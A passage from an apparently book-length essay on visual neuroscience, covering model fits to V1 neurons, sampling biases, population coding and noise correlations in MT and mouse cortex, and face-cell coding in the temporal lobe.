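Olshausen and Field estimated that about 85% of V1 remained unexplained. They judged that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of its neurons, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses. Multiplying these rough fractions gives 12 to 16% explained.

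The 40% figure is based mostly on an argument about how experimenters find cells. They lower the electrode until they hear spikes, so they are likely to miss a cell that is nearly silent. Spikes also take a lot of energy, and physiologists have calculated from the brain's energy consumption that neurons in primate cortex can average only about one spike per second. Many published recordings have background rates well above that.

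A short calculation shows how large the bias could be. If firing rates across the population follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, and an experimenter notices only cells firing faster than a threshold *T*, then the share of cells noticed is *e*^(−*T*) and their average rate is 1 + *T*. With a threshold of 1 spike per second, the experimenter misses 63% of the cells and reports an average rate twice the true one. Olshausen and Field estimated the loss from low firing rates at 50 to 60%. They added 5 to 10% for cells whose spikes are too small to detect and another 5 to 10% for cells that experimenters abandon as unresponsive, then allowed for overlap.

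The 40% is a reasoned guess, because nobody had counted the unrecorded cells at the time. The multiplication also treats all of those cells as completely unexplained. If they followed the same formulas as the recorded cells, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70%, even though nobody would understand the recorded cells any better.

Explained variance also has problems as a measure of understanding. Suppose a cell fires 0, 10, 0 and 10 spikes in four successive moments, and a model predicts 0, 5, 0 and 5. The model gets the timing right but halves the spike counts. By the usual formula (one minus the squared error divided by the variance), it explains only 50% of the variance, even though its correlation with the responses is perfect. Carandini and colleagues point out that their own contributors used different measures, stimuli and time scales, which makes the scores hard to compare. A model's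 score also depends on the stimulus. A linear-nonlinear model of one retinal cell explained 81% of the variance for a flickering spot, but Jonathan Demb, who reported the result, expected the model to do much worse if almost anything about the flicker changed.

A low score at least shows that the model is missing something. In the thalamus, the linear model predicts nearly every firing event but mostly gets its size wrong, which adding a gain control can often correct. Olshausen objected that V1 cells responded when the model predicted no response, and were silent when it predicted one. Tolhurst was less worried, and thought additions to the same basic model could handle most of the known failures. In 2005 nobody had yet built a V1 model with all the known additions and tested it on films, so the disagreement was unresolved.

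### Stimuli, categories and context

Besides the biased sample and the failures on natural scenes, Olshausen and Field listed three problems with the accepted view of V1, concerning stimuli, theories and context.

A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ different images. Experimenters can't test them all, and they have mostly chosen spots, bars and gratings. These would be enough for a linear system, where the response to any image is the sum of the responses to its parts. V1 cells are nonlinear, so their responses to the parts of an image may not predict their response to the whole.

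The choice of stimulus can also create categories. Physiologists often use drifting gratings to distinguish simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell's stays elevated, so they measure the ratio of the fluctuation in firing to the average. Cells form two clusters on this ratio. But Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued in 2002 that the ratio can produce two clusters even when the underlying property varies smoothly from cell to cell. The clusters therefore don't prove that there are two types of cell, though there may be.

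A receptive field describes only part of what drives a cell. Fewer than 5% of the excitatory connections in layer 4 of V1 come from the thalamus, and most of the rest come from other cortical cells. In one experiment that Olshausen cites, surrounding a line with a texture outside the receptive field reduced the responses of 122 monkey cells by 34% on average. William Vinje and Gallant showed V1 cells a natural film through a window the size of the receptive field, then through one four times as wide. The wider view made the cells more selective, and each spike carried on average 1.85 times as much information about the film. Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, found that V1 neurons acquire this sensitivity to natural surroundings only through normal visual experience after the eyes open.

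Activity in the rest of the cortex also affects a cell's response. Amos Arieli and colleagues reported in 1996 that ongoing activity in the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variation in a V1 neuron's response. Olshausen concluded that predicting one neuron may require recording many others simultaneously. That would raise the explained variance, but it might add nothing about what the neuron contributes to vision, since a cell's neighbours can predict its fluctuations even when those fluctuations are unrelated to the image.

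### A survey of mice

The Allen Institute for Brain Science tried to remove several of these biases at once. It showed every mouse the same gratings, spots, photographs and film clips, an approach that *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* contrasts with the older practice of adjusting stimuli by hand to suit each neuron. Its researchers recorded with two-photon calcium imaging, which makes active cells brighten under a microscope, so they could detect cells they had not searched for.

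de Vries, Lecoq and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale standardized physiological survey reveals functional organization of the mouse visual*, cortex, analysed nearly 60,000 neurons from six visual areas in 243 awake mice. They sorted the cells by which kinds of stimulus each responded to reliably. Most classes responded to some kinds and not others, and the largest class responded reliably to none. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, fewer than 10% of the neurons fitted the textbook model. De Vries did not think the earlier work was mistaken. As she put it in the Allen Institute's announcement, the cells it described turned out to be a very small fraction of the total.

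The survey probably gives strong support to Olshausen and Field's argument about sampling. The institute's headline, *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds*, goes further than the data, because a cell that responded to nothing in the stimulus set may respond to something outside it. Michael Buice, one of the survey's leaders, had already prepared ten hours of nature documentaries to test this. Mice also see much less sharply than cats and monkeys, the animals in which the textbook model originated, so the result may not hold for them.

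Calcium imaging has its own bias, because a single spike may produce too little light to detect. In 2021 Joshua Siegle and colleagues at the institute compared the imaging data with recordings from silicon probes, which detect spikes directly, in mice shown the same stimuli. The probe recordings had a larger share of responsive cells, and cells looked more selective in the imaging data. Applying a simulation of the calcium signal to the probe data removed some of the difference. The rest depended partly on which cells the analysts kept, which would be expected if probes are also biased toward active neurons. The true share of unresponsive cells in mouse V1 is therefore probably lower than the imaging survey suggests and higher than the probe recordings suggest.

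### How many dimensions a population uses

Recording thousands of cells at once also lets researchers study the population response directly. In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues reported imaging about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 simultaneously while the animal saw 2,800 natural images. The response to each image is a point in the state space, and the points form a cloud. Stringer and colleagues found the direction along which the cloud is most spread out, then the next most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove noise, they showed each image twice and counted only the spread that repeated.

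Stringer and colleagues found that the variance of V1 activity along the *n*th direction fell off roughly as 1/*n*, so it was much less concentrated in a few directions than it would be if the cells mostly repeated each other. With exactly that rule and 2,800 directions, the first 40 would hold half of the variance and the remaining 2,760 would share the other half. No single cell's tuning curve would reveal those small components, because each is a faint pattern across thousands of cells.

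They also proved a limit on how slowly the variance can fall. If the stimuli vary in *d* ways and the variance along the *n*th direction falls as *n*^(−α), then α must be greater than 1 + 2/*d* for the code to be smooth. Otherwise, tiny changes in the image cause large changes in the response. Natural images vary in many ways, so their limit is close to 1, which is about the value measured. Gratings that differ only in angle have *d* = 1, so α must exceed 3 and the variance falls at least eightfold from the first direction to the second. An experimenter who shows only gratings will therefore find a simple, low-dimensional response, even if V1 is capable of more complex ones. The recordings also agreed with the limit for gratings and simplified images.

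The result shows that the small components exist and depend on the image, and that describing V1 by a handful of tuning properties leaves them out. It doesn't show that the mouse uses them.

### Deep networks as models of V1

Deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of filters with a nonlinear step after each, now predict V1 responses better than the older formulas. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues tested several models on V1 neurons of awake monkeys that saw thousands of briefly flashed still images. They took a network already trained to name the objects in photographs and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal activity to each neuron. This explained about half of the explainable variance. A network they trained from scratch on the neurons did about as well, and both beat linear-nonlinear models and banks of Gabor filters. Responses to stills are easier to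 predict than responses to films, so the improvement over the 40% for simulated natural viewing may be smaller than it appears.

Some of the gain comes from better filters. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared network models of macaque V1 with different first-stage filters. Models whose filters had more complicated shapes predicted the neurons' responses much better than models that started with Gabor functions. The advantage was largest for neurons that earlier tests had identified as preferring complex patterns.

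The most ambitious model so far is of the mouse. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in 2025, describes one large network trained on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. Part of the network is shared by all the mice. For a new mouse, the researchers keep that part fixed and fit only the rest, which takes far less recording than starting afresh. The model predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, such as drifting dots and noise patterns, a test that the receptive-field formulas tended to fail. It could also predict a neuron's anatomical type and something about its connections, using data from a related project that mapped the wiring of the same tissue.

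Researchers often call such a model a digital twin. The University of Göttingen, one of the institutions involved, suggests that experimenters could test ideas on the model first, then try the promising ones in animals. Edgar Walker and colleagues had already done this in 2019 with an earlier model of mouse V1. They searched for the image that made each simulated neuron fire most, then showed these images to the real neurons, which responded more strongly than to control images. Many of the images contained corners or checkerboards and looked little like Gabor patches. This method removes much of the guesswork from finding a preferred stimulus, but it still finds only one stimulus for each cell.

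### Better prediction and better explanation

Researchers can use a network with millions of fitted weights to predict a neuron's responses and still not know why the neuron responds as it does. But they can test simpler hypotheses on the network, in place of the real neuron, as often as they like.

In 2021, Max Burg, Cadena and colleagues built a compact model of monkey V1 with one layer of filters and a normalization step, and learned from the data which filters divide the responses of which others. The model predicted responses to natural images better than the classical models but less well than the deep networks. Its weights showed that, inside the receptive field, filters of similar orientation did most of the dividing, whereas in the textbook version all orientations contribute equally. I think this is a larger gain in understanding than the few extra points of variance that a deep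 network explains.

The normalization formula is also compatible with more than one mechanism. Heeger attributed the division to inhibition from neighbouring cells. By 2002 some of the model's proponents had proposed instead that the connections from the thalamus weaken with use. Carandini and colleagues remark that the arithmetic stayed more or less the same. It took experiments on the circuit to tell the two mechanisms apart, because predicting firing rates more accurately would not have done so.

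Zhaoping (2026), in *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?*, distinguishes how individual V1 neurons transform their inputs, which she credits Hubel and Wiesel with establishing, from what V1 as a whole is for. Even a perfect model of every neuron would leave the second question open. Her own theory, developed since about 2000, is that V1 helps determine where the eyes look next. In this theory, each place in the image gets a priority equal to the highest firing rate among the cells that respond to it, whether the most active cell prefers a vertical line or a red one. A vertical bar among horizontal ones stands out because cells that prefer the same orientation suppress one another, and the cell responding to the vertical bar escapes this suppression. If she is right, the part of the brain that directs gaze uses V1's signals but ignores the preferences that tuning curves measure.

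## Motion neurons in area MT and the information in correlated activity

Neither a tuning curve nor an accurate model of a neuron's firing can show whether the animal relies on that neuron. In the late 1980s William Newsome, Kenneth Britten, Anthony Movshon and their colleagues addressed this question more directly. They recorded from neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area beyond V1, while a monkey made a judgement that might depend on them, and compared each neuron's accuracy with the monkey's. Their results are the strongest for single neurons outside V1.

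In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) explain that they chose MT because more than 90% of its neurons are selective for direction, firing strongly for motion in one direction and much less for motion in the opposite one. Neurons with the same preferred direction also sit together in columns, as neurons with the same preferred orientation do in a monkey's V1.

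### Comparing a neuron with a monkey

The monkey looks at a patch of flickering dots. Some percentage of the dots, called the coherence, shift together in one direction, while the rest reappear at random places. At 0% coherence there is no overall motion. At the coherences that monkeys find difficult, hardly any dot keeps moving for more than two steps, so the monkey can't succeed by following one dot. After two seconds the patch disappears, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two lights. It gets a drop of water or juice if it is correct.

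The experimenters fitted the task to each neuron. They placed the patch over its receptive field, matched the patch's size and speed to the neuron's preferences, and used only the preferred direction and its opposite. They then plotted the monkey's proportion of correct answers *p* against the coherence *x* and fitted the curve

$$p = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-(x/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets the steepness and α is the threshold, the coherence at which the monkey is right 82% of the time.

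They derived a comparable curve for the neuron by imagining an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. A simple rule picks the preferred direction of whichever neuron fires more spikes. The antineuron's responses to rightward motion should resemble the recorded neuron's responses to leftward motion, so nobody has to find an actual antineuron. The rule's accuracy is therefore the chance that a random spike count from the preferred-direction trials exceeds one from the opposite-direction trials. If the preferred direction gave 12, 15 and 20 spikes on three trials and the opposite direction gave 8, 13 and 14, the preferred-direction count is higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the rule is right 78% of the time. Repeating this at each coherence produces a "neurometric" curve with its own threshold.

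Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, made this comparison for 216 neurons in three monkeys. One typical neuron had a threshold of 4.4% coherence, compared with 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. On average, a neuron's threshold was 1.19 times the monkey's. For 109 of the 216 neurons, the neuron's curve and the monkey's were statistically indistinguishable. Some neurons did much better than the monkey, including one with a threshold of 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%, and others did much worse.

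Earlier comparisons, mostly in V1, had found that only the best neurons came close to the animal's performance. Most of those studies had used neural and behavioural data from different times, different conditions and often different species. Britten and colleagues collected both in the same trials, with a stimulus chosen to suit the neuron, which probably explains at least some of the difference in results.

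However, the neurons' thresholds matched the monkeys' only on average. Across experiments, a neuron's threshold correlated only weakly with the monkey's (0.29). After Britten and colleagues allowed for which monkey it was and for the size, position and speed of the stimulus, the neuron's threshold explained only another 2% of the variance in the monkey's threshold. The monkey was evidently not depending on the particular neuron being recorded.

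### Lesions and microstimulation

Newsome and colleagues also destroyed a small part of MT with a toxin. The monkey's motion thresholds rose three- to eightfold on the side of the visual field opposite the lesion and stayed the same on the other side. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes as well as before. Its motion thresholds recovered within a week of practice. In another monkey, destroying all of MT on one side of the brain left a smaller but permanent deficit, so pathways outside MT can make up some of the loss.

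A lesion can't show whether MT supplies the signal about direction or only provides a general drive that some other area needs. Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome distinguished these possibilities in 1990 by passing a weak current through the electrode while the monkey watched the dots. The current could directly activate neurons within roughly 85 micrometres of the tip, and they picked sites where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres. They stimulated on a random half of the trials.

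If the monkey reads direction from these neurons, the current should make it report their preferred direction more often. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those the monkey's answers shifted towards the preferred direction. The shift was as large as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved coherently in that direction at one site, and another 20.1% at a second site. Both figures exceed the typical neuron's threshold of 4.4% coherence. In one electrode track, Newsome and colleagues shifted the monkey's answers in opposite directions by stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart. When the dots were outside the receptive field of the stimulated neurons, the effect largely or entirely disappeared.

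This is good evidence that monkeys use the direction signals in MT, but it concerns clusters of neurons. The experiment was also feasible only because of the columns. In an area where neighbouring neurons prefer different directions, the same current would activate neurons with a mixture of preferences and might not bias the animal toward any particular direction. Newsome and colleagues add that they designed the dots to give MT as much useful signal as possible and other neurons as little as possible, so other kinds of motion perception may depend less on MT.

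### Why doesn't the monkey do better?

MT contains many direction-selective neurons. If a single one is about as accurate as the monkey, a monkey that averaged 100 of them should have about a tenth of the noise and a far lower threshold. To explain why the monkey does no better than a single neuron, Britten and colleagues suggested that it might use only a few neurons, or many whose noise is partly shared.

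Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded simultaneously from pairs of MT neurons and measured how their spike counts varied when the stimulus was the same. The noise correlation between the two neurons averaged only 0.12. They showed that even this weak a correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging across neurons.

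The reason is easiest to see with a formula. Let **f′** be the list of the neurons' tuning slopes, which gives the change in each neuron's average response per unit change in the stimulus. Let Σ be the noise covariance, a square table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. If a linear decoder has weights **w**, a unit change in the stimulus moves its average output by **w**ᵀ**f′**, and the variance of that output is **w**ᵀΣ**w**. The quantity to maximize is the squared signal divided by the noise variance, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets its upper limit:

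$$\frac{(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{f}')^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}} \;\le\; \mathbf{f}'^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{f}' = J$$

The weights **w** = Σ⁻¹**f′** reach this limit. *J* is the linear Fisher information, the population version of the earlier single-neuron measure. Solla (2006) explains in *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* that the inverse of the Fisher information is the smallest squared error an unbiased estimate can have, so the smallest typical error is 1/√*J*.

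If the neurons' noise is independent, each neuron contributes its squared slope divided by its variance, and *J* is the sum of these contributions. The best weight for each neuron is then its slope divided by its variance, as *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) describes.

For correlated noise, take *N* neurons with slopes of 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of *c* between every pair. The neurons are interchangeable, so the best decoder simply averages them. The average has a slope of 1 and a variance of (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)/*N*, which gives

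$$J = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

As *N* grows, *J* levels off at 1/*c* because averaging removes each neuron's independent noise but leaves the noise they share.

| Neurons averaged | *J* with independent noise | *J* with correlation 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 |

With a correlation of 0.12, increasing the pool from 100 neurons to 1,000 barely improves thresholds. Thresholds should fall in proportion to √*J*, so even these correlated neurons could support a threshold about 2.9 times lower than a single neuron's. The monkeys' thresholds were only 1.19 times lower, which correlation alone doesn't fully explain. Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, accounted for the remaining gap with a simulation. It fitted the data best when each decision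 drew on at least 100 weakly correlated neurons, including many that were not very sensitive to the motion, and when combining their signals added more noise.

The simulation also had to reproduce an observation from *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*. When a monkey sees the same dots repeatedly, it tends to choose a neuron's preferred direction on the trials when that neuron fires more. The effect is small, with the neuron's firing predicting the choice about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 100 independent neurons, the effect would be even smaller, because each neuron's noise would have a correlation of only 0.10 with the average. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.12, each neuron's correlation with the average rises to 0.36. Shared noise makes a neuron's link with behaviour easier to detect but harder to interpret,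 because a neuron that the monkey ignores will still predict its choices if it shares noise with neurons that the monkey uses.

### An untuned neuron can add information

Correlated noise does not always reduce information. Suppose that neuron 1 has a slope of 1, neuron 2 has a slope of 0, both have a variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of *c* = 0.8. Neuron 2 has a flat tuning curve and carries no information about the stimulus by itself. But its response is a fairly good measurement of the noise in neuron 1. Subtract 0.8 times neuron 2's response from neuron 1's, and the slope is still 1 while the variance drops to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. Therefore

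$$J = \frac{1}{1-c^2} = \frac{1}{0.36} \approx 2.8$$

compared with 1 for neuron 1 alone. The pair is nearly three times as informative as its only tuned member, and a survey that kept only tuned neurons would have thrown the other one away. In the coin-flip pair described earlier, neither neuron was tuned and a linear decoder was useless. Here a weighted sum is enough, which makes the case more plausible biologically, although 0.8 is far above the correlations that Zohary and colleagues measured.

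Physiologists now take this possibility into account. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues recorded from mouse V1 and found that about a third of the neurons had no appreciable tuning to the moving stripes. They kept these cells in the analysis because untuned neurons might contribute through their noise.

The effect of a correlation depends on the slopes. If half of the slopes in the example with *N* neurons are changed to −1 and every correlation stays at *c*, the best decoder subtracts one half's total from the other's. The shared noise cancels, and *J* = *N*/(1 − *c*), which grows without limit as *N* increases. Physiologists have usually found higher correlations between neurons with similar tuning, in which case the subtraction removes only some of the shared noise. But Kafashan and colleagues point out that real neurons'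 tuning is more varied than Zohary and colleagues assumed, and with enough variety the information may keep growing despite such correlations.

### Noise that looks like the stimulus

In 2014 Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues worked out which correlations do impose a limit. A change in the stimulus moves the population's average response in the state space in the direction **f′**. Noise that moves the response in the same direction is impossible to distinguish from a real change in the stimulus. Suppose that noise of this kind has variance ε and adds to other noise Σ₀, which by itself would allow information *J*₀. Then

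$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{f}'\mathbf{f}'^{\mathsf T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = \frac{J_0}{1+\varepsilon J_0}$$

*J* can't exceed 1/ε, however large *J*₀ becomes. The example with equal slopes is the special case ε = *c*, because the shared noise raises and lowers all the responses together, exactly as the stimulus does.

*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a reason to expect such noise in the cortex. Cortical neurons get their input from a smaller number of neurons and inherit its noise. If noise in the eye makes a bar at 45° produce the signals of a bar at 46°, every neuron in V1 will respond as if the bar were at 46°, and adding more V1 neurons can't correct the error.

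These correlations can be very small. Suppose that each neuron has a variance of 1 and a slope of 0.1 per degree, and that inherited noise limits the population to a typical error of 1°, so ε = 1. The inherited noise then adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the covariance of each pair. Pairwise correlations vary by much more than that for other reasons, so an experimenter recording two neurons at a time is unlikely to notice it. Yet 1,900 neurons would hold 95% of the information that an unlimited number could hold.

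### Does information level off in large recordings?

Researchers can also record many neurons at once and plot *J* against the number included, instead of looking for tiny correlations. In 2020 Oleg Rumyantsev, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues reported that in mouse visual cortex, shared noise already limited the information in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The largest pattern of shared noise was at right angles to the signal and did not reduce the information, but patterns about a tenth as large caused the limit.

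Kafashan and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in four mice that watched faint drifting stripes. Information about the stripes' direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the noise correlations but preserves the tuning curves, information grew linearly. They fitted the real data with Moreno-Bote's formula, letting *J*₀ increase by the same amount with each neuron, and predicted that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in mouse V1, would hold 95% of the information. Most of the neurons were informative, but their information largely overlapped.

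Some direct evidence also comes from monkeys. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, which concerns judgements of depth, reports that pairs of neurons had higher correlations when the product of their tuning slopes was larger, as the theory predicts. It also reports that the limiting correlations were weaker over longer periods, so an animal with more time to judge may escape part of the limit.

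The latest analysis comes to the opposite conclusion. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice, made while the animals saw stripes at angles between 43° and 47°. They split the noise into patterns at right angles to one another, each with a variance λ and an angle θ to the signal, so that

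$$J = |\mathbf{f}'|^2 \sum_i \frac{\cos^2\theta_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The squared length of the signal, |**f′**|², grows in proportion to the number of neurons, *N*. If a noise pattern's variance grows just as fast, its contribution to *J* stops increasing. In the mice, the variance of the largest patterns did grow this fast, and those patterns overlapped with the signal. But enough of the signal lay along weaker patterns, whose variance grew more slowly, that *J* kept rising. Moosavi and colleagues estimate that in one mouse *J* eventually grows as *N* to the power 0.517.

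The two predictions are far apart for a brain of realistic size. Under the 2026 estimate, ten times as many neurons hold about 3.3 times as much information. On Kafashan and colleagues' curve, a population that already holds 95% of the information can gain only about another 5%, however many neurons are added. One study used faint stripes in directions 45° apart and the other used small differences in angle, so each could be right about its own task. Both studies also extrapolate. Kafashan and colleagues mainly compared a straight line with a curve that levels off, and with a few hundred neurons, a curve that bends but keeps rising could look much like one that levels off. Moosavi and colleagues had far more neurons but only about 2,500 trials for each of their two stimulus groups, too few to measure the noise of 20,000 neurons completely, and they estimated a key exponent from groups of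 1,000 to 2,500 neurons. Their conclusion still held after a correction for the limited number of trials.

V1 can't hold more information about an image than the eye sends it, so the information can't keep growing forever. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out this limit. It is still unsettled whether the information levels off with far fewer neurons than V1 contains.

### Information that an animal may not use

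A limit on the information in V1 may hardly matter to the animal. In 2021 Carsen Stringer and colleagues, whose recordings Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed, reported that a decoder could use activity in mouse V1 to distinguish stripes whose orientations differed by about 0.35°. Other laboratories had measured behavioural thresholds in mice that were almost 100 times larger. Processing after V1 seems to lose most of the information that a decoder can extract.

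Leor Katz and colleagues showed in 2016 that even activity closely tied to a decision may be unnecessary for it. They trained monkeys to judge the direction of motion and recorded from MT and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a parietal area involved in eye movements. The firing of LIP neurons builds up as evidence accumulates, and its fluctuations predicted the monkeys' choices much better than those of MT neurons did. They then used a drug to silence each area temporarily. Silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them. The drug was working in LIP, because it changed which target the monkeys picked when they were free to look at either. Ranking the two areas by how well they predicted choices would therefore have given the wrong order of importance for this task.

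Signals about a choice can also reach a sensory area from elsewhere in the brain after the decision has begun to form. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) used inactivation to separate these signals from those that contribute to the choice. The experimenters measured how well slow voltage fluctuations in MT and V4 predicted monkeys' choices before and after silencing nearby neurons. They attributed the predictive signals to distinct sources that appear in different frequency bands.

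Results from other experiments on LIP conflict with those of Katz and colleagues. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* cites two studies in which silencing LIP on one side of the brain biased monkeys' choices towards that side, and one in which it had no effect. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes experiments by David Freedman and colleagues in which LIP had a causal role when monkeys sorted motion into categories. Whether LIP has a causal role may depend on the task. LIP also contains neurons selective for the number of items on a screen, but *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* found no special role for the area when monkeys compared numbers.

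Compensation probably explains some of the disagreement. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that silencing LIP on one side in four monkeys produced clear biases at first. These faded within a session, and further over several sessions, even though the neurons were still silent. Katz and colleagues had looked for such changes over trials and sessions and found none, so their monkeys would have to have compensated very quickly. If they did, LIP might normally contribute to the decision even though the monkeys could manage without it.

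## Face cells and concept cells in the temporal lobe

Experimenters studying MT already knew that direction of motion mattered there, so they could build a task around it. Nobody knew which property to vary in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), on the underside of the temporal lobe. IT is the last mainly visual stage of the pathway that deals with shape, and monkeys that lose it have trouble telling objects apart. Physiologists began recording there in the 1960s using Hubel and Wiesel's method of looking for the stimulus that made each cell fire most.

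### Hands, faces and the best of what was tried

Charles Gross and his colleagues described one such search in 1972. A cell in a macaque's IT responded to none of the light patterns they projected, but it fired vigorously when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next twelve hours testing paper cutouts and ranked the shapes by the cell's response. The ranking matched how much each shape looked, to the experimenters, like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and it didn't match any simple physical property.

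Gross's group and others later found many cells that respond much more to faces than to other objects. According to *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, a 2021 review of this work, many of these face cells keep responding when the face changes in size, contrast, lighting or position, but only if its features are in the right arrangement. The review also reports that a single face cell usually responds to several faces, to different degrees.

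In the early 1990s Keiji Tanaka's laboratory made the search more systematic. The experimenters showed an anaesthetised monkey a large collection of objects, picked the one that made the recorded cell respond most strongly, and simplified its picture step by step, keeping each change that left the response intact. One cell that responded to a tiger's head responded about as well to a white square with two black rectangles on it. Most of the features they found were more complicated than a bar but simpler than an object. Each of these features appears in many different objects, so one cell's response isn't enough to identify an object.

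Stimulus reduction starts from one object and finds the simplest version of it that still makes the cell respond. Starting from another object, or removing the parts in a different order, may produce a different result. There are too many possible stimuli to test them all. In V1, an experimenter could vary the angle, width and length of a line one at a time. A face or a tool has far more properties, and the best value of one often depends on the others. An experimenter tests a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, so a cell's "best stimulus" is only the best of those.

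In a 2019 experiment, Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues generated pictures with a neural network and used a cell's responses to choose which ones to keep and combine. After many rounds, the resulting pictures often drove the cell harder than any photograph in the comparison set. Researchers use a similar search to find the pictures that most excite artificial units. This kind of search finds a higher peak in the response, but it doesn't show how the response falls away from that peak or whether there are other peaks.

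Brain imaging helped physiologists decide where to put the electrode. Each hemisphere of a macaque has six patches of cortex that are more active for faces than for other objects, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*. Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues reported in 2006 that 97% of the visually responsive cells in one of these patches preferred faces. An experimenter recording there can show only faces and vary them finely.

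Even "face" may be a slightly wrong description of what these cells respond to. Most of these tests showed isolated objects on a plain background. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) showed two macaques complex natural scenes and found that face cells also respond to the part of a picture where a face ought to be, such as the place above a body, even if something else is there.

### Fifty numbers for a face

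Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, measured how each cell's response changes across a space of faces, instead of looking for the face that excites it most. They started with 200 photographs and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as the corners of the eyes. The positions of the landmarks describe the face's shape. They then warped every photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, and used "appearance" to mean the differences that remained, such as skin tone and the look of the eyes. Finally, they found the 25 directions in which shape varied most and the 25 in which appearance varied most. Fifty numbers therefore specify a face, and they are all zero for the average face.

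Researchers generated 2,000 realistic faces by drawing random values for fifty dimensions of shape and appearance. They showed the faces to two macaques, presenting each face three to five times for 150 milliseconds. They recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in an anterior patch at a later stage of processing. Each cell's response rose or fell steadily along some of the dimensions, about six on average. Cells in the middle patches depended mostly on shape, and those in the anterior patch mostly on appearance.

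A steady slope along each dimension means that a weighted sum describes the cell:

$$r = c_0 + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_{50} f_{50}$$

Here *f*₁ to *f*₅₀ are the face's numbers and *c*₁ to *c*₅₀ are the cell's weights. The weights define a direction in face space, called the cell's preferred axis. The cell's response depends only on how far the face lies along this axis.

If every cell works like this, the faces can be recovered from the responses by solving the equations backwards. Chang and Tsao fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 faces, used it to estimate the fifty numbers describing the remaining face, and repeated this for each face in turn. The reconstructed faces closely resembled the ones the monkey had seen. When the decoder had to pick the right face out of 40, it succeeded about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

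The decoder combined responses that the experimenters had recorded from one cell at a time, so its input lacked the noise that cells share when they respond together. This shared noise limits, or occasionally improves, how well a brain can decode the cells' responses.

### One axis and many equivalent faces

The weighted sum makes a less obvious prediction. A hypothetical cell that responds to only two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, might fire at *r* = 20 + 4*f*₁ + 3*f*₂ spikes per second.

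| Face | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average face | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 28 |
| C | 5 | −4 | 28 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 45 |

Faces A, B and C drive the cell equally, although B and C are on opposite sides of the average face in both features. Any change along the direction (3, −4) has no effect on the cell, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. With 50 features, there are 49 such independent directions.

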